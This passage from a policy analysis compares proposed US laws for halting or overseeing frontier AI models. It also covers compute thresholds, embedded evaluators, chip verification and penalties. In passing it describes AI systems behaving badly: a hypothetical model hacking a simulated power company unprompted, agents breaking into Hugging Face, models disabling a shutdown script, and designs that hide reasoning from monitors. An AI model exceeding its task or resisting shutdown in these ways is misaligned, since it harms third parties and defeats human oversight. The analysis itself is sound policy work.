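| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | NSA, through its recommendations | – | Homeland Security | Congress, in the statute |
| Finding required | Present or impending risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, near-term risk of the same harm from three named causes | No emergency; review is routine | "Serious and immediate danger" | Catastrophic harm, possible or actual (accounts differ) | That a model is superintelligent; none for the pause |
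| Time allowed | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | – | 30 days, plus up to 30 | – | – | Pause lasts until the new agency exists |
| Appeal | Department hearing, then federal court | Judge rules before any halt | – | "Due process" promised | – | – |
| Penalty | $10 million a day for defying an order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | – | – | Civil penalties | – | – |
| Effect on state law | Blocks rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Blocks some rules on the same subjects | – | Federal minimum; states may go further | – | – |

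### One worrying test under four of the bills

In a hypothetical case, a very large developer uses a new model only internally, to write software. On 1 March, its staff give the model routine repair work on a simulated network. In 3 of 100 runs, the model breaks into a simulated electricity company without being asked. Engineers estimate that a real attack of this kind would cost between $300 million and $3 billion. They do not know whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

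Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might not have to tell the government immediately. Nothing has gone wrong outside a test, so there is probably no incident to report, and the next summary of risks from internal use might be almost three months away. Early warning may therefore depend on the verifier's access to the company's records. If the verifier sees the results and decides on 10 March that the risk is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary by 13 March, and the secretary could suspend the model that day. If the company used its full 10 days to request a hearing, it would have a decision by 22 April. A final order issued on that date would last until 21 July.

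The bill's definition of "imminent" probably would not prevent this order. The $1 billion threshold is a bigger obstacle. It applies to the size of the possible disaster, not the average loss, so a small chance of $3 billion in damage could be enough if a court considered that chance material. But only damage to or loss of property counts toward the threshold. If a blackout destroyed $600 million of equipment and data and cost businesses $1.4 billion in sales, the company could argue that only the $600 million counted. The secretary might do better to rely on the casualty threshold, because a long power failure could easily injure more than 50 people.

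Anthropic's draft would also require an outside evaluator to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the model could keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. A cautious judge might refuse, because "near-term" seems to require that the risk be close in time, and the company would point out that nobody is planning an attack and that the model attacked nothing in 97 of 100 runs. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the judge would have no earlier case for comparison.

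Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could not act while the model stayed inside the company, unless the Commerce Department's rules counted internal use as deployment. If the company decided to sell the model and gave the agency access on 1 April, the review could last until 31 May. The agency could recommend better safeguards without showing imminent harm or meeting a damage threshold, and the company would generally have to add them before release. Evidence too weak to convince a judge in March might be ample by May, but the model would have been in use inside the company all that time.

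Descriptions of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on when Homeland Security could shut a system down. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", which would let the department act on the test results. Crowell & Moring describes a power to shut systems down when they cause certain catastrophic incidents. On that reading, officials would have to wait for a real attack. In either case, the company would already have a working shutdown mechanism, which none of the other three proposals clearly requires.

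### Defining superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill avoids these arguments about evidence by prohibiting a class of models in advance. But someone still has to decide which models belong to that class, and "superintelligence" is probably the hardest term to define in any of the bills.

One approach compares AI with people. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement in favour of a prohibition described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is easy to understand but almost impossible to enforce. An official can't test essentially all tasks, and a developer could defend a model, even one able to break into any bank, by finding a few tasks that it did badly.

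The Sanders-Casar bill lists dangerous abilities instead. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. An agency can test for each, but existing models already show the first two to some degree. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent gain in research speed to AI, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2025 the research group Palisade also reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a shutdown script during experiments.

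The ban's scope therefore depends on whether a model must meet one criterion or all of them. If one were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already sell. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could make its model legal by ensuring that it always accepted shutdown. That would improve safety, but a person could still use the model to attack a power grid. The criteria also need numerical thresholds. Otherwise, the ban could cover a program that accelerates AI research only a little by helping engineers find bugs 5 percent faster.

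Khanna's planned ban on models "capable of recursive self-improvement" has the same problem of degree, because companies already use AI to help build successor models. The criminal penalties make precision even more important, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give fair warning of what it forbids.

Congress could also postpone the definition and set up a federal testing programme first, as a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, proposed. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would have helped Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and developed options for controlling it, including nationalisation. Legislators would then have better evidence for a definition, but developers could keep building more powerful models while officials gathered that evidence.

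### What a pause above 10^25 FLOP would cover

A pause on "advanced" development is easier to define because legislators can use a compute threshold. If they chose 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, the pause would cover far more than superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that amount. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

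Many companies can now afford to train at that level. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million. A company with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks. The pause would therefore stop well-funded start-ups as well as the leading laboratories, even if their models were much weaker than ones already on sale.

It would still miss some capable models. It would have prohibited training Meta's Llama 3.1 but allowed DeepSeek's V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 on many of DeepSeek's own tests.

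Legislators would also have to decide whether the limit covers further training of an existing model. If it did, a company might be unable to train a model already above the limit to refuse dangerous requests or stop misbehaving. If it did not, the leading companies could keep making their current models more capable while nobody else could train a competitor. An exemption for safety training would help, but it would be as hard to police as the one in Amodei's waiting period.

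A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most small companies, because training at that level costs ten times as much as at 10^25, but it would also let more of the AI race continue.

### The new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. As of 1 December, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But concern about data centres is often about electricity bills and does not necessarily imply support for limits on models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House.

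The Democratic majorities are large, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would still need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives with every member voting, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Trump has rejected binding limits and will be president until January 2029.

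Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI development, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably achievable but that a strong bill could not yet survive a veto. He sees signs of wider support for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, which are mostly measures for finding or containing danger. A power to stop training would be harder to pass, and he expects that passing it would take another incident at least as shocking as the one at Hugging Face.

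Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea. Without a special committee, a bill that covers testing, national security and emergency shutdowns may have to pass through several committees, any of which can delay it.

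Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This would answer Carson and Bullock's main objection and bring the bill closer to the Jacobs outline. But Obernolte had not accepted the changes as of 1 December, and Trahan might proceed without him. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main purposes, and the president has tried to suppress state AI laws by executive order. If Trahan lets states keep stricter rules, she may win over safety groups but lose Republican votes she would need to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

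Legislators could avoid some of these obstacles by attaching AI rules to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A president can still veto such a bill, but at greater political risk. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him within ten days. This approach suits short provisions with support in both parties. Wiblin suggests starting with proper funding for CAISI, which any system of compulsory tests would probably need. Adding the whole FRONTIER Act would be harder, because it runs to 74 pages and its sponsors disagree about state law.

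Opponents of regulation can use the same method, and in December 2025 they tried and failed to add preemption to the defence bill. This year's negotiations concern chip exports to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both support adding limits, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. None of the provisions that Lau and colleagues list as of 1 December would give an American official the power to halt an American model.

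## What makes oversight enforceable

American law already has a test for whether the government should accept a company's promise. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can allow a risky deal on conditions. Each condition must be likely to work, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce it. A promise to take data protection seriously would fail this test, but a promise to keep customers' data on American servers can pass because an inspector can check where the servers are and who has logged in.

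In the White House Accord, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of control. A former CFIUS official writes in Homeland Security News Wire that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

CFIUS also starts from a stronger position than most proposed AI regulators would, because the president can block a deal if the conditions aren't good enough. The Department of Justice, which helps negotiate the conditions, says it won't sign an agreement with a company it expects to cheat, even with monitoring. A regulator that can't refuse a model has to deal with every developer, including those it doesn't trust.

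Even so, CFIUS has struggled with enforcement. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the committee had no documented process for deciding when to act, which made it harder to respond to some violations. CFIUS can reopen a deal or ask a court for an injunction, but as of February 2025 it had only imposed fines, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025). The largest fine it has announced, in 2024, was $60 million, about seven hours of revenue for T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to data and to report it promptly.

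### What an inspector would have to see

| Limit | What an inspector must observe | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for training | Number of chips, hours of use, and what they were computing | Partly outside, in buildings, power use and chip sales; the rest in the developer's records |
| Review before release | When the model went on sale, and whether it is the version that officials tested | Mostly public |
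| Duty to test | Prompts, tools and full results, including failed and discarded runs | Developer's records |
| Protection of model weights | Who can copy them, and whether a hired attacker can steal them | Inside the company |
| Wait before internal use | Which model each researcher and automated system used, and for what | Inside the company |
| Capability threshold | What the strongest unreleased model can do when testers try hard | Inside, with access to the model |
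| Duty to keep a working shutdown | A drill that stops every running copy | Inside; impossible once the weights are public |

The wait before internal use is the hardest of these to check. Suppose on day 20 of a 60-day wait, an engineer asks the new model to find a bug in the code that will train its successor. No satellite or electricity meter would show this. An inspector would need to see the log of the request, know which project the engineer was working on, and judge whether the bug fix counted as safety research. The company could also have the model write thousands of practice problems for a safety study, then use them as training data once the wait was over.

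In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that most of the best information on automated AI research stays inside the companies. They would legally require developers to disclose how they manage the risks, but let them decide whether to publish the underlying science. They also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, which would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research. Officials would know from such a report when to start watching, but they would still need someone inside the company to check whether it kept to any required waiting period.

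### Chips, power and data centres

Large training runs are easier to spot than small ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 26,000 chips for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the chips draw about 36 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use. That is too much to hide in an office building, but a developer could hide the run in a larger data centre. At a site that draws a gigawatt, it would account for less than 4 percent of the power, and an inspector couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

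Data-centre operators could report which customers use enough chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. But a developer that splits this work equally among five companies would use only 2 × 10^25 FLOP at each, so a regulator would have to add up the reports. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

The chips themselves could provide better evidence, though some methods are much further along than others. Checking a chip's location is fairly practical. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software for customers who want it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three bills,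 including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

Location does not reveal what a chip is computing. Some current chips can also produce a signed statement that they are genuine and run approved software, but it says nothing about the size of a training run. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each record. If a company secretly used 26,000 of its million chips, a check of 100 chips would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them:

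1 − (1 − 0.026)^100 ≈ 0.93

Sampling records from chips would take little effort, but chips on the market don't keep the necessary records, and methods for proving how a developer trained a full-size model are still being researched. A compute limit today therefore relies on companies' declarations and whatever officials can learn from chip sales, electricity use and site visits.

### Evaluators inside the company

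Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any slowdown verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison shows what AI evaluators lack. Federal examiners work year-round at the largest American banks. The law entitles them to the bank's records, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices and can remove its executives.

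In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's permission to publish.

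The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of in written text. That would weaken monitoring that relies on reading the text. Wiblin wants Congress to ask OpenAI for all its experiments on whether one such design, the looped transformer, makes models harder to monitor. An evaluator who can't see the architecture might not know to request such experiments.

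Redactions have already limited a METR report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a regulator bound by secrecy, as bank examiners are, could still see them.

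OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of assessors' teams and can choose which staff they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows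 its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

Even with unlimited access, auditors would struggle with the volume of material. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced a similar problem. Mother Jones reports that the three of them had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident.

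Bank supervision also shows that supervisors can see a problem and fail to stop it. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cites research that closely supervised banks are safer and just as profitable, and warns of pressure to reduce the number of examiners. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr's review of the collapse concluded that the supervisors had acted too slowly. METR has even less power than they did, because all it can do with a bad finding is publish it.

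### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. The Cato Institute still prefers this arrangement to government licensing, which it thinks would make the system rigid. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public commitments, although it concedes that the White House Accord does not specify the penalties.

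The best evidence on what makes oversight enforceable comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their pollution auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories polluted less. Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a second AI auditor might honestly disagree with the first. Still, the experiment suggests that an agency should assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and decide whether a developer may dismiss one.

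*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends further safeguards used in finance, including limits on selling other services to audit clients and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited. It notes that many experts in the field own shares in frontier companies. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but does accept free use of the companies' models. Developers therefore can't pressure METR by withholding fees, though they can still stop inviting it to evaluate their models.

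Whistleblowers can reveal what a company keeps from its auditors. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who noticed colleagues breaking a waiting period would probably not qualify. California's general labour law would protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but it offers much less protection to someone who reports a danger that is still legal. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside safety researchers. Mowshowitz says the firings may discourage others from speaking to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

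### Aircraft, reactors and medicines

American aviation regulators let manufacturers do much of their own certification. Boeing employees acted on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it approved the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they felt undue pressure. During development, Boeing changed a piece of flight software so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and important FAA officials did not know. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

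The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing had more engineers and knew the aircraft better, and an AI regulator would face the same temptation. But aviation regulators have a century of accident records that show how aircraft fail. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can also gain new abilities when its users give it better instructions. An AI regulator that copied the FAA's methods would therefore know much less about what to look for.

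The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. Its inspectors were at Davis-Besse in Ohio while acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick. Workers found the hole in March 2002. The Government Accountability Office later reported that inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised what they meant or passed the information on properly. Commission staff had drafted an order to close the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that the wish to spare the owner financial harm had strongly influenced that decision. Its chairman disputed the finding.

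Evaluators embedded at an AI company could just as easily misread an early sign, as OpenAI's own staff did before the Hugging Face breach. Their job is in some ways harder than a reactor inspector's, because a reactor works in much the same way for decades, which lets the inspector learn what normal looks like, and a reactor can't behave better because someone is watching.

Drug regulation is the clearest example of successful oversight. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law allowed sales after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, repeatedly found the safety evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 cases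 in the United States. These occurred partly because the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which needed no approval. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on such use and required the FDA to approve new drugs before companies could sell them.

The two gaps in the thalidomide law have close parallels in AI. The American AI Security Act would let a developer go ahead if officials missed their deadline, and a review that applies only to release leaves internal use uncontrolled, much as the old drug law did with investigational use. But a pill has a fixed composition, and researchers can test it on volunteers and count the injuries, while no one can deliberately cause a catastrophe to measure an AI system's risk. A developer also can't recall published weights the way a drug company can recall unsold pills.

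### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue releases its next model 20 days sooner by ignoring a 60-day waiting period. If that model raises revenue by 10 percent, those 20 days are worth about $219 million.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of detection needed to deter |
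|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 13 minutes of revenue | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million for each of the 20 days | $200 million, or about 2 days of revenue | No chance is high enough |
| 3 percent of annual turnover | $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue | 18 percent |
| 90-day halt of models that bring in half the revenue | $4.9 billion, or 45 days of revenue | 4.4 percent |

The first three rows use the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, the FRONTIER Act's daily fine for defying an order, and the EU's maximum fine. If outsiders have only a 2 percent chance of learning what happened inside the company, even the halt is too weak. Embedded evaluators who raise that chance to 20 percent would make the EU's fine sufficient, so better observation can substitute for a much larger penalty.

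A halt can cost a company far more than a fine. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX. A year earlier, it had estimated that the grounding of the aircraft would cost it more than $18 billion, over 70 times as much. But a halt also hurts customers, so officials may hesitate to order one, as they did at Davis-Besse. A regulator therefore also needs smaller penalties that it is willing to use often.

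California is testing how older laws apply to AI companies. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at $40 billion a year. But courts can count far more violations than that. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million, partly under the same unfair competition law, for misleading marketing of medical implants.

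The other remedies could matter more to OpenAI. Bonta wants it to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would require the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments. A judge can enforce such an order if it names the systems to monitor and somebody can inspect them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

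OpenAI itself told the state about the 80 incidents. If honest reports become evidence for fines, other developers may look less carefully. Since 1976, American aviation has addressed this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly fine developers much more for concealed failures than for reported ones. If a concealed incident has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, the fine for concealment has to be more than ten times the fine for a reported one to make reporting the cheaper choice.

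Personal liability penalises the executive who took the risk, who might otherwise keep a bonus while shareholders pay the company's fine. A chief executive who has to sign a statement that the company observed the waiting period, and who could go to prison for knowingly lying, has a strong reason to check. But blame may fall on someone junior. The only individual prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A law should name the responsible officer in advance. It should also penalise a failure to make reasonable checks, because otherwise the officer could avoid liability by not finding out.

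### Staff and pay

Skilled officials can find flaws that developers miss. In 2025 CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That work was voluntary and covered one product. Putting six people inside each of the twelve developers with a published safety framework would take 72 evaluators. At $250,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost $18 million a year, almost twice CAISI's budget of $10 million, before any spending on computers.

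Pay is a further obstacle. American civil service salaries are usually capped at just under $200,000, while frontier developers often advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares. UK AISI has advertised most technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, high by British government standards, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has shown that a government body can attract good researchers for less than the companies pay, but it has no enforcement powers. Enforcement also requires lawyers and investigators. In late 2025 Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this purpose, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

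Funding should be the easiest of these problems to solve. Even at $500,000 each, the 72 evaluators would cost $36 million a year, about eight hours of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A levy on developers could pay for them, as long as the agency, not the companies, sets the evaluators' salaries and tasks.

### Across borders

A government can usually enforce its rules against a foreign developer that has customers, staff or assets in its territory. Without those, it may be able to do little. The American message board 4chan sued Britain's Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025 and refused to pay when Ofcom fined it that October. A country could block a foreign AI service, but blocking would not remove model weights that people had already downloaded, or stop a foreign developer's agents from breaking into the country's computers.

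Governments could recognise each other's audits, share incident reports and serve each other's orders on companies. After the Medicare break-in, for example, Australian investigators needed records that OpenAI held in the United States. An agreement could have required OpenAI to preserve the records and American officials to help obtain them.

None of this would work between the United States and China without much more trust or much better verification. Amodei describes the channel they agreed on in September as a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither government has to let the other inspect anything, so the hotline can't show whether either side is keeping to a limit. The political obstacles are just as large. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt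 to curb Chinese AI.

A hotline also depends on governments being willing to report their own failures. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. An AI system that escapes control inside a Chinese or American data centre may leave no trace abroad until it attacks something.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspectors during the Cold War. A 1987 treaty banning certain missiles let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors stayed at the factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, checking what left the plant without seeing most of what happened inside. A compute limit might allow something similar, with inspectors counting the chips that enter a data centre and sampling what the chips are used for.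 Enforcing a waiting period on internal use would be more intrusive, because Chinese and American officials would have to read the work logs of each other's laboratories.
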